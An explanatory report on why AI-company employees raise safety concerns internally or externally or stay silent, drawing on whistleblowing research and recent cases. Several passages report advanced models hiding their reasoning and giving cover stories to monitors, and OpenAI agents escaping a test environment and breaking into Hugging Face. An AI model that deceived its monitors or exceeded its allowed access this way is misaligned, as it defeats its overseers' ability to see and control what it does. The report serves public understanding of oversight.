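# Why AI Company Employees Report Safety Concerns, Inside or Outside the Company, and Why Many Stay Silent

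## What it means to report a safety concern at an AI developer

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. Their employees sometimes believe that the company is creating or hiding a serious risk. For example, it may be about to release a model without proper testing, or it may leave a known fault unfixed. This report calls any such act, omission or decision a safety failure, whether or not it breaks a law. An employee who learns of one can keep quiet, raise it inside the company, or report it to someone outside.

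In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The researchers allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

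### What only staff can see

Much of the information relevant to an AI model's risks never leaves the company that built it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the most advanced of these sometimes hide their reasoning or give a cover story to the people monitoring it. Outsiders can't check such claims because they can't run the models.

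Trade secrecy and copyright may also obstruct disclosure, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which treats whistleblowing as one way round them. Companies sometimes voluntarily give outsiders access to internal records. After OpenAI's software agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI chose to let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its records.

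The general worry is already public. Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making models do what people intend) wrote publicly in September 2026 that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The details stay inside the company, such as which test was skipped, on which model, and who decided to skip it. People who know these details can still disagree about what they mean. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills think the control problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models.

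In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer learns that managers cut short a test for dangerous capabilities so that a model could ship on time. Such tests check whether a model could do severe harm, on its own or when misused. For instance, Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), tracks whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or offensive cyber operations, and whether it has advanced autonomy. Nobody outside the company knows that the test stopped early, and the engineer does not know whether the missing part would have found anything.

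*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives a harsher example, in which an engineer finds a severe flaw and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up about it. A case with neither the flaw nor the threat is less dramatic and much harder to judge.

### What counts as whistleblowing

*Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the American management scholars Near and Miceli, gives the standard definition of whistleblowing. Under this definition, whistleblowers are current or former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them.

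A whistleblower has to be a current or former member of the organization. Our engineer qualifies and would still qualify after resigning, but a journalist who uncovered the shortened test would not. Contractors are a harder case, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats whether legal protection should cover them as a central question.

The whistleblower also lacks the authority to stop the practice. An engineer who could order the test rerun would not need to report anything. Near and Miceli do include people whose job is to report wrongdoing, such as internal auditors, and they say these people may still face unofficial pressure to keep quiet. This matters at AI developers, where some of the people in the best-known disputes were safety researchers, whose job was to find problems.

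"Illegitimate" practices include much more than illegal ones. Near and Miceli, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, call an act illegitimate when an organisation's members and the wider society do not accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. An employee who merely dislikes a decision and suggests a better one is not blowing the whistle.

I suspect most of the trouble for AI lies here. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Near and Miceli's definition can cover those risks, but it also leaves many borderline cases. One employee may regard training a more powerful model as reckless and beyond any company's right, while a colleague may see it as a business decision that she would have made differently. The engineer's case looks clearer if the company had promised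 to run the test in full than if it had promised nothing.

Scholars disagreed about the last part of the definition, the recipient. Some earlier writers counted only reports made outside the organisation as true whistleblowing. Others included internal complaints, so long as they reached someone besides the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included both internal and external reports, partly because nobody had yet gathered the data to show how much the two differ. They also suspected that telling anyone at all might be threatening, since it shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing. On their definition, an engineer who writes to the company's board and one who rings a newspaper are both whistleblowers.

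### Voice, silence and the two kinds of report

Voice is broader than whistleblowing. It means any concern or disagreement that an employee expresses to someone more senior, including a remark in a meeting. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the three, wrote that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Those warnings count as voice even if he never filed a formal complaint. OpenAI says that spirited and highly critical safety debates happen there every day.

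Silence means knowingly withholding a concern from people who could act on it, so an engineer who never heard about the shortened test does not count as silent. Real examples are hard to find because people who say nothing leave no record. The closest evidence is testimony about pressure to stay quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. When he left, he risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Someone who signed such an agreement and then withheld a safety concern would clearly count as silent.

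An internal report goes to a manager, a safety or compliance team, a hotline or the board. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

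An external report goes to a regulator, a legislator, another outside body, a journalist or the public. Employees made an external report when they told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

### From the manager to the newspaper

Internal and external reporting are better thought of as the ends of a range. The closest recipient for an engineer's concern is a manager, followed by the safety team. Some companies add a formal channel. Microsoft's framework, for example, lets staff report concerns about AI governance through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they choose. The board of directors is a more senior recipient. Schuett and colleagues propose an ethics board as another contact point, independent of management but inside the company or bound to it by contract, so that sensitive information need not go far beyond the company. Outside recipients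 range from evaluators working under contract to regulators, then journalists, and finally the public.

The further outward a report goes, the less control the company has over the information and the harder it is for the employee to withdraw the report. A manager can discuss a concern privately and then drop it, which is no longer possible once an article about it has been published.

Cases in the middle of the range are hard to label, as the October 2026 dismissals show. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but "talking to METR was my job". His colleague Mikita Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers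 after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) prints OpenAI's statement at length. In it, OpenAI says that an investigation found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter describes, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

It is unclear from the public record who is right, but the same conversation with a contracted evaluator can count as ordinary internal work under one account and as a leak under the other.

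A single document can be both an internal and an external report. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's leadership and safety committees, then posted it on X. In the letter, they maintain that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (2026).

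### The decision as a sequence

Near and Miceli insisted that whistleblowing is a process and not a single event. Their model has four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and then whether to report it; the organisation decides whether to stop the activity and then whether to punish the person who reported it. It helps to cut the employee's side a little finer:

1. The engineer notices something. A colleague mentions, say, that the test finished early.
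2. The engineer judges it wrong, or doesn't. The testers may have had all the data they needed. Near and Miceli expected people to reach this judgement more readily when the evidence is unambiguous and the act conflicts with their own values or the company's stated ones.
3. The engineer judges it theirs to act on. Other people know about the test too, and some of them are more senior.
4. The engineer chooses silence or a recipient.
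5. The company responds. It may finish the test, explain why it stopped, ignore the report or punish the engineer.
6. The engineer chooses again, in the light of that response.

An engineer whose manager ignores a concern can take it to the board, and then to a regulator. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found this shift towards outside recipients. Punishment can also give employees a new grievance, which they must then decide whether to report. The October letter, for example, deals with the dismissals as well as the monitoring of models. Employees who stayed silent may reconsider too, but once the model has shipped, a report can no longer delay its release.

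Near and Miceli asserted that every case must pass through their steps in order, but they called the existing evidence sparse in the same paper, and real thinking is probably messier. An engineer who dreads the fourth step has a motive to decide, at the second, that the test was long enough after all. It is still useful to distinguish the steps, because a person can stop at any of them and the reasons for stopping differ.

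### Where the evidence comes from

Almost none of the research on these steps took place at AI developers. Some of it is theory, like Near and Miceli's model, and much of the rest relies on hypothetical cases. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of factors associated with the intention to blow the whistle. In 117 of them (53.9%), participants read about imagined wrongdoing and said whether they would report it. In another 70, participants gave general views. Only 30 dealt with past events. So most of this research measures what people say they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

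The participants included students, government employees, accountants, nurses, police officers and athletes, but the review does not list AI staff among them. The findings also sometimes conflict. Of twelve studies that looked at gender, five found women more willing to report and seven found men more willing.

Laboratory experiments let a researcher change one thing at a time. In a 1983 study by Martin, Buckman and Murray, which Near and Miceli describe, people played unfairly treated employees. Those told that their position was critical to the organisation were more likely to fight back, but only through less legitimate tactics such as work slowdowns. The experiment did not test going outside the organisation, and no participant risked a real job.

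Surveys come closer to real decisions. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) collected questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. Among those who had seen what they considered wrongdoing, people with convincing evidence of something serious were more likely to have reported it. These findings depend on what respondents chose to tell the researchers. Records of actual cases partly avoid this problem, but the cases that leave a public record tend to be the famous ones.

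Accounts by AI staff are the most direct evidence on this subject but the hardest to generalise from, because they come from people who decided to speak, and nobody knows how many colleagues saw the same things and said nothing. Some of those who spoke did so anonymously, and some were in open dispute with a former employer.

The older research can still suggest what to look for, since having clear evidence and someone they trust to report to probably matters to engineers as well as nurses. But a hospital's reporting rate is a poor guide to what our engineer will do. A nurse who sees a colleague give the wrong drug knows it was the wrong drug, whereas our engineer is worried about a harm that has not happened and may never happen.

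## How employees judge that something is wrong and theirs to report

An engineer who hears that a test ended early may think nothing of it. To report it, the engineer must first decide that ending the test early was wrong, and then that they are partly responsible for doing something about it. Much of the theory about these two judgements grew out of research on why people fail to help strangers in emergencies.

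### Noticing, interpreting and taking responsibility

In the 1960s, after a notorious murder in New York, the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley began to study why witnesses to an emergency so often do nothing. In their model, a bystander must complete five steps to help, which Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology* lists as noticing that something is amiss, defining it as an emergency, assessing one's own responsibility, deciding how to help, and acting. Latané and Darley did not think indifference explained why witnesses failed to help. A Lumen Learning textbook describes the support for their model as substantial.

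The management scholars Janelle Dozier and Marcia Miceli adapted this model to whistleblowing in 1985. They treated whistleblowing as prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour intended to benefit others, even if the person also hopes to gain from it. Their version replaces the emergency with an activity that an employee considers wrong and serious enough to deserve action.

Noticing a problem is harder for an engineer than for a bystander in the street. Everyone nearby can see a person collapse, but the only sign of a shortened test may be a log file showing that 70 of 100 tasks ran. The engineer then has to work out whether the missing 30 tasks matter, since they may repeat earlier work or may be the hardest ones. A bystander has only seconds to decide, while the engineer has time to check the test plan or ask the person who ran the test. The extra time also makes it easier to find an innocent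 explanation and stop looking.

Responsibility comes third. An engineer who maintains the testing software will probably feel more of it than one who overheard the news at lunch.

Evidence from real workplaces gives the prosocial account some support. *Individual and Situational Correlates of Whistle-Blowing* (Miceli and Near, 1988) analysed survey data from people who had observed wrongdoing in 22 organisations. Those in professional positions and those with more positive reactions to their work were more likely to have reported it. This counts against the idea that whistleblowers are mostly disgruntled staff. Because the survey was taken afterwards, it can't establish whether people go through the steps in Dozier and Miceli's order.

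### When many colleagues know the same fact

If eight people know the test stopped early, a report may be no more likely than if only one person knew. *A Summary of the Bystander Effect* gives three reasons from Darley and Latané: each person feels less responsible, expects less of the blame if nobody acts, and may assume that someone else is already dealing with the problem. An engineer who thinks "the safety team must have raised this" is making that last assumption, and the safety team may be assuming the same about the research lead.

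Other people's reactions also affect how someone interprets an event. In a 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported it. If people in groups of three had each behaved as they would alone, at least one person would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only 38%. There were only eight groups, so that figure is imprecise, but the gap is large. The participants could see one another sitting calmly, and many who didn't report the smoke had decided it was harmless.

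Workplaces offer similar cues. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) start from the theory that people look to those around them to learn what is acceptable, especially when they are uncertain. They predict that an ethical supervisor will encourage internal reports, more so when co-workers also seem ethical. If the engineer's teammates seem unconcerned about the shortened test, that is evidence that the test did not matter, but it is weak evidence if they are all just following one another.

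Unlike strangers in a smoky room, colleagues can ask each other over several days whether anyone has raised the matter. A company can also give a named person the duty to act, which should make responsibility less diffuse, but everyone else may then treat the problem as that person's alone.

### A mistake or a choice

Wrongdoing involves blame, which the bystander model does little to explain because a stranger can need help without anyone being at fault. *The Decision to Blow the Whistle* (Gundlach, Douglas and Martinko, 2003) combines earlier research on whistleblowing with attribution theory, the psychology of how people explain the causes of events.

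Gundlach and colleagues propose that an observer first considers why the act happened, including whether the people involved could have controlled it, whether they intended it, and whether the cause is likely to persist and lead to the act happening again. From this, the observer judges how responsible those people are. Hollings (2013), in *Help them to speak*, a study of reluctant whistleblowers in New Zealand, explains that in the model the observer also weighs costs and benefits, which combine with these judgements to shape the observer's emotions and the decision to speak. Gundlach and colleagues expected anger to encourage reporting and fear to encourage silence.

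A manager might end the test early through an honest mistake, wrongly believing that another team has already run the remaining tasks. She could have checked, so the error was controllable, but she did not intend to leave anything untested and will probably be more careful next time. The engineer is likely to hold her only mildly responsible. Telling her seems the obvious response, and she has good reason to be grateful.

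Now suppose managers have cut the same test short for the third release in a row. After the second, a tester warned them in writing that the later tasks were the most likely to reveal a dangerous capability, but they stopped the test early again to meet the launch date. The managers controlled the decision and knew what they were leaving out, and the same deadline pressure will return with the next launch. The engineer will probably hold them responsible and may doubt that telling them again would achieve anything.

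If the 30 missing tasks would have revealed that the model can help someone build a weapon, the public faces the same danger whether the manager left them out carelessly or deliberately. This is a weakness in using blame to decide whether to act. An engineer who likes the manager and accepts her explanation may let the matter drop once she has apologised, even though the tasks still have not been run.

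The model also assumes that people reason carefully, which they may not do. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2001 that moral judgements usually come first, as quick intuitions, and that people find reasons for them afterwards. If he is right, the engineer may feel at once that the managers did wrong and only then decide that they must have intended it. The engineer could still use the questions about control, intention and recurrence to check that first reaction.

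### What makes the judgement hard in AI

When a test is unfinished, the company does not know whether the model is dangerous, so the engineer has to judge whether it is wrong to take a risk of unknown size.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case because the harm did occur. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who saw the risk before the evaluation began. The model got out of its test environment by exploiting a vulnerability that nobody had known about, so this employee could not have pointed to it. At most, the employee could have argued that a model this good at finding vulnerabilities might find one, and before July a sensible colleague could have called that speculation.

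Experts also disagree about how large the risks are. The insiders who spoke to Mills, for example, disagreed on whether the control problem is fixable. An engineer who asks two respected colleagues about the shortened test may get sincere, confident and opposite answers, and still not know whether to act.

Employees may also miss a problem because each of them knows only part of it. A tester may know that 30 tasks did not run, while a policy specialist knows that the company promised a full test and a security engineer knows that the safeguards were designed on the assumption that the model would pass it. None of these facts is alarming by itself, so if the three never share them, no one judges that something is wrong.

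Employees sometimes have to infer what their work will be used for. One engineer, whom Widder and colleagues interviewed for the study described below, was working on telecommunications software when a manager mentioned the main client's name. From the name and what the device did, he inferred that it would probably be used mainly for government surveillance. He may have been right, but he had only partial information.

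### Dangerous but lawful

Asking only whether anyone has broken the law avoids these difficulties but misses many serious risks from advanced AI, which, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, are not yet illegal. The engineer can rely on an existing legal line and need not estimate any probabilities. But if no law requires the company to finish the test, the engineer will find nothing to report, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

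The main alternative is to ask whether the conduct creates a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a phrase from American law protecting federal employees. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the test under such laws is how serious and how likely a risk is, even if nobody has broken a rule. The employee needs a reasonable belief in the danger but does not have to prove it.

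A general fear that the company is moving too fast may be substantial, but it isn't specific. An engineer who says "the biological-weapons test on the model we release on Friday stopped before the hardest tasks" is raising a specific concern. Whether it is substantial depends on facts the engineer lacks, such as what the missing tasks measured and whether earlier models came close to failing them. An engineer who found that the previous model had barely passed would have a much stronger case than one who knew only that the test was cut short.

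The danger standard therefore covers problems that the illegality standard misses, but it is harder to apply. Two reasonable engineers could disagree about whether the same shortened test meets it. I think that difficulty is worth accepting when the technology changes faster than the law, although it means some people will raise concerns that come to nothing.

A broken company promise is an appealing middle standard because the engineer can check the log file against the published safety policy without settling any dispute among experts. Bullock and Arnold strongly oppose requiring such a breach for legal protection, because companies would then have a reason to promise less. Their objection concerns the law, and a broken promise can still help an individual decide that something has gone wrong. The absence of one is less informative, since a company with a vague policy can take large risks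 without breaching it.

It is unclear how much these standards influence what employees do. Miceli, Near and Schwenk found in 1991 that observers were no more likely to report illegal acts than less serious kinds of wrongdoing. Miceli and Near's 1985 survey linked the seriousness of wrongdoing to reporting, but Fritzsche found no significant link in 1988. Researchers in that period mostly measured seriousness as financial loss, which is a poor measure of the chance that a model helps cause a disaster. Legal thresholds also vary, so an engineer who is right about a danger may still lack protection.

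### What software and AI staff say about their concerns

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how engineers form these judgements. The researchers asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and let them decide what counted as ethical. The survey ran from May to August 2022 and drew 115 responses from people with an average of 17 years' coding experience. The researchers then interviewed 21 of the respondents.

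Military uses were the most common concern (raised by 17 respondents), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Widder and colleagues also sorted the concerns by scope. The narrowest were about bugs, followed by features that managers wanted, whole products, and the company's reason for existing.

The scope of a concern greatly affected what happened to it. When an engineer noticed a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, everyone was eager to investigate, and the cause was a data entry error. The same engineer objected to a feature that would round off the coordinates of houses, because it would wrongly deny some people insurance. He proposed a fix, but the client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, objected to the business itself. "It's not really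 a concern you can raise," he said, since it amounted to asking the founders to shut the company.

The shortened test could fall at either end of this range. If it was an honest mistake, it resembles the crane fault, and the company has its own reasons to fix it. If it was a repeated choice, it calls into question how the company trades safety against speed. After reading the same log file, one engineer may therefore have a quick conversation about it while another concludes that there is no point in speaking.

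Respondents with concerns suggested technical fixes, asked to move to another project, did the work badly on purpose, or resigned. One interviewee gathered documents intending to take them to the FBI, but did not go through with it. Another worried that a facial identification project would enable surveillance, and persuaded managers to change course partly by arguing that the team was too small to do it. No one had to treat that concern as an ethical complaint to resolve it, so a company's records of formal reports would probably not include it.

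Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers mainly need more power to resolve problems, and that training them to spot problems is not enough. Money, immigration status and workplace culture limited what their respondents felt able to do. The conclusion is plausible, but the study cannot show that spotting problems is easy, because it recruited people who had already spotted one. The researchers warn that their sample can't show how common any concern is. Only one interviewee worked at a large technology company at the time, and many were contractors or worked outside the technology industry.

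Newer surveys are larger but less detailed. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool for surveilling citizens.

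IT Brew goes too far in taking the second figure to mean that most engineers would turn a blind eye. Some of the 74% may have thought such a tool justified, and so had nothing to ignore. Others may have thought it wrong but expected to build it anyway. The figure doesn't separate the two groups, and the question was hypothetical.

In *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in AI development roles across 43 countries, including managers, developers and security specialists, and found that respondents' familiarity with AI ethics principles varied. If it also varies within a single company, colleagues may judge the shortened test with quite different ideas of what the company owes the public.

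None of these surveys focuses on the companies that build the most advanced models. Research on software engineering more broadly doesn't fill the gap, as Hunt and Ferrario, in *A Review of How Whistleblowing is Studied in Software Engineering*, found a lack of studies of whistleblowing in practice. More direct evidence may come from an anonymous survey designed by Coventry University and AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. The survey is for staff at six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and includes questions on how concerns are evaluated. Its results will cover only those who choose to answer.

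### When the employee may be mistaken

Managers could fairly object that an engineer who sees only part of a project is poorly placed to judge whether it is dangerous. The testers, for example, may have had results from elsewhere that made the last 30 tasks unnecessary. People who spend their days thinking about catastrophe may also start to see signs of it where there are none. A false alarm can delay a release and damage the reputation of someone who did nothing wrong.

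The usual reply is that the engineer is requesting an investigation, so they don't have to know that the model is dangerous. They need only a good reason to think that somebody with fuller access should look. On this view, missing context is often a reason to report, because the recipient can obtain the test plan and question the managers, while the engineer cannot.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four AI companies said their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. The companies were describing their own rules, and an engineer would also want to know how managers treated the last person whose concern proved unfounded.

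The reply also means that an engineer who asks for an investigation should separate what they saw from what they inferred, and should make the easy checks first. It is fair to report that "the log shows 70 of 100 tasks, and I could not find out why," even if there turns out to be a good reason. The same evidence would not justify reporting that "management is hiding a dangerous model."

How well the reply works depends on who receives the report. A safety team or a regulator can investigate privately and find that nothing was wrong. Bullock and Arnold warn that a government without a clear process for handling reports may leave important information unused. A newspaper can investigate too, but it usually can't see the company's test records, and readers may take the published story as a verdict, whatever the engineer intended.

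## Reporting as a weighing of costs and benefits

An engineer may be sure that the shortened test was wrong and still say nothing, because reporting it could end their career without delaying the release. The cost-benefit account treats this choice as a comparison of expected gains and losses. The most similar theory in psychology is expectancy theory, which researchers first developed to explain what motivates employees. In *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, Al-Thani and Wright (2026) apply it to reporting. On their account, people come forward if they believe that doing so would stop the wrongdoing or punish the wrongdoer, and if they value the results.

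### The formula

In its simplest form, the value of reporting, compared with silence, is

p × V − r × L

Here p is the chance that the report fixes the problem, V is what the fix is worth to the person reporting, r is the chance of retaliation, and L is what that person would lose from it. Silence counts as zero, so someone who follows the account reports only if the result is positive, and picks the recipient with the highest result.

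Finishing the test might prevent a disaster that kills thousands of people, but V includes those lives only to the extent that the engineer cares about them. A purely selfish engineer would have a very small V because their own share of the danger is small, yet they would bear all of the retaliation.

Here, p is the difference that the engineer's report makes, so p is zero if a colleague would get the test finished anyway.

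Two further terms make the formula more realistic. One is a possible reward, which equals the chance of receiving it (q) times its size (R). The other is the discomfort of silence (D), meaning the guilt or worry that the engineer would avoid by speaking. The full version is

p × V + q × R + D − r × L

### The engineer's choice in numbers

This example uses invented numbers, measured in years of pay. The engineer would give up four years' pay to see the test finished (V = 4), and retaliation would cost the engineer three (L = 3). The example leaves out rewards and discomfort for now.

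The engineer thinks an internal report has a 0.3 chance of working and a 0.15 chance of bringing retaliation. Its value is 0.3 × 4 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.75. A report to a regulator is more likely to work (0.5) but much more likely to bring retaliation (0.6), so its value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.6 × 3, or 0.2. Both are better than silence, but the internal report has the higher value, so the engineer goes to the manager.

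Now suppose the engineer hears that this manager ignored the last two people who raised a concern, and lowers the estimated chance that an internal report will succeed to 0.05. The internal report is now worth −0.25, while the external report is still worth 0.2, so the engineer reports externally. The decision changed because the engineer lost confidence in the manager, not because the engineer became braver or angrier.

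If the engineer then learns that the regulator has few powers over AI companies, the chance that an external report succeeds might fall to 0.4. That report would be worth −0.2, and the engineer would stay silent.

| What the engineer believes | Internal report | External report | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager may well act | 0.75 | 0.20 | Report internally |
| The manager will probably ignore it | −0.25 | 0.20 | Report externally |
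| The manager will probably ignore it and the regulator is weak | −0.25 | −0.20 | Stay silent |

The engineers in the top and bottom rows care equally about the test, but a manager who heard no complaints might conclude that nobody was worried.

The formula also offers a selfish explanation for the bystander effect. Suppose there is an even chance that a colleague will get the test finished without the engineer. The engineer's report then adds only 0.15 to the chance of a fix, and the value of reporting internally falls from 0.75 to 0.15. If every colleague reasons this way, the test may stay unfinished even though they all want it done.

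Nobody can estimate these chances accurately enough to tell 0.5 from 0.4, yet the outcome of the last case depends on that difference. The account is therefore poor at predicting what one person will do. It is better at predicting the direction of change across many people, for instance that more of them will report if they expect someone to act.

A large field experiment supports that prediction. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (2021), Fiorin telephoned 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education and asked them to report, in confidence, which colleagues had been absent from school. Fiorin told some employees that the ministry might see their reports and penalise the absentees, and guaranteed others that it would not. Among employees offered no money, 15.2% reported a recent absence when their reports could have consequences, compared with 6.4% when they could not.

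Fear of retaliation was also linked to less reporting. Three-quarters of the participants thought they might face problems for reporting an absence, and they were about 8 percentage points less likely to report one than the others. This second result is weaker evidence because Fiorin did not assign the fear at random, so fearful people may differ in other ways.

### What AI staff stand to lose

Pay at AI developers is high enough to make L unusually large. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few employees get offers like that. High pay can also reduce L, since someone who has saved ten years' salary can survive a dismissal that would ruin a recent graduate.

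Much of the pay at AI companies comes as equity, which employees usually earn in stages. They normally lose whatever has not vested when they leave. An engineer who is six months from a large vesting date therefore has a reason to wait before reporting a safety concern, even if the model will be released within days.

Staff on work visas may have to leave the country if they are fired. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States give international AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for people who help investigators. This would help an engineer who reported to the American government but not one who had only told a manager.

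The labour market is small too. Beri and Baker quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared San Francisco to an "AI-researcher-college-town" where the same small circle works and socialises. If an engineer reports one employer, the next may already have heard about it. Losing friends may also hurt more when most of them work in the same field.

Reporting doesn't always harm a person's career. Many of the AI and technology whistleblowers in AIWI's case studies stayed in the field or founded nonprofits. Shane Jones, who raised concerns in 2024 about violent images from Microsoft's image generator, still worked at Microsoft when AIWI last updated its list. Beri and Baker studied 30 famous cases from many industries and found that whistleblowing harmed the person's career in about half and helped it in at least 17%. But an engineer whose report never becomes public can't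 expect to become a speaker or campaigner, as famous whistleblowers can.

The benefits are harder to estimate. An engineer who believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may value preventing one very highly, which makes V large, but may also doubt that anyone will act on a report. Such distrust discouraged the whistleblower in at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases. All of those people reported anyway, and the distrust may be more common among people who never did.

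### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024 is the best-known case of an AI employee facing this choice with a known amount of money at stake. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. Employees who resign expect to lose unvested shares, but Kokotajlo had already earned his. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law offered him little protection.

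His refusal did not fix any safety failure by itself, but it left him free to criticise the company later, whenever he thought it would do some good. A cost like this is very hard to justify in the formula. Suppose our engineer also had to give up two years' pay, for certain, to keep the right to go outside. An external report worth 0.2 would then be worth −1.8, and V would have to rise from 4 to 7.6 for the report to break even.

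When OpenAI backed down in May 2024, it said it would not cancel former employees' vested equity. It also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares. But he had refused to sign before he knew how the company would respond, so the outcome alone doesn't show the risk he took.

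Kokotajlo signed the "Right to Warn" letter the following month and later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI. AIWI credits him and the letter with influencing SB 53, a California law that protects some disclosures about catastrophic AI risks. AIWI campaigns for such protections, and it is hard to know how much any one person influenced the law.

The change to the exit papers also meant that everyone who left afterwards had less to lose by speaking. A purely selfish employee would have ignored that benefit, since it went almost entirely to other people.

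### Whether rewards bring people forward

Most of the evidence on money comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought each fraud to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

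Employees exposed 17% of the frauds overall, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in all other industries.

Dyck and colleagues think money explains most of this gap. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the American government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. Three such cases in the sample had settled, and the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

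They also tested other explanations. Regulation alone made no detectable difference, though it might have made employees more alert to wrongdoing. Companies with fewer layers of management did have more employee whistleblowers, but the healthcare effect remained about as large after accounting for this. The prospect of a reward did not seem to attract bad cases, since the share of frivolous suits was lower in healthcare than elsewhere.

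The study compares whole industries, which may differ in unmeasured ways, and its detailed analysis covers only 27 employee whistleblowers. It also leaves out frauds that stayed hidden.

An experiment can isolate the effect of the reward. For *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) recruited 471 participants at a Californian university and put some of them into small "firms", each with a manager and two employees. After some team-building tasks, the manager could break the law. Doing so would double a fund the firm's members shared, but take money from six other participants who played the public.

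Each employee had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee 5 units (worth $2.50) and the manager 14, and it did not compensate the public. In half of the conditions, the employee received a 10-unit reward, which turned the loss into a gain. Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public knew about the harm to them and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

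| Did the public know of the harm? | Could the public judge the whistleblower? | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four settings and had no effect in the fourth. The employees had much less at stake than a career, and there were only about 26 of them in each cell. Even so, the experiment's results agree with the fraud data.

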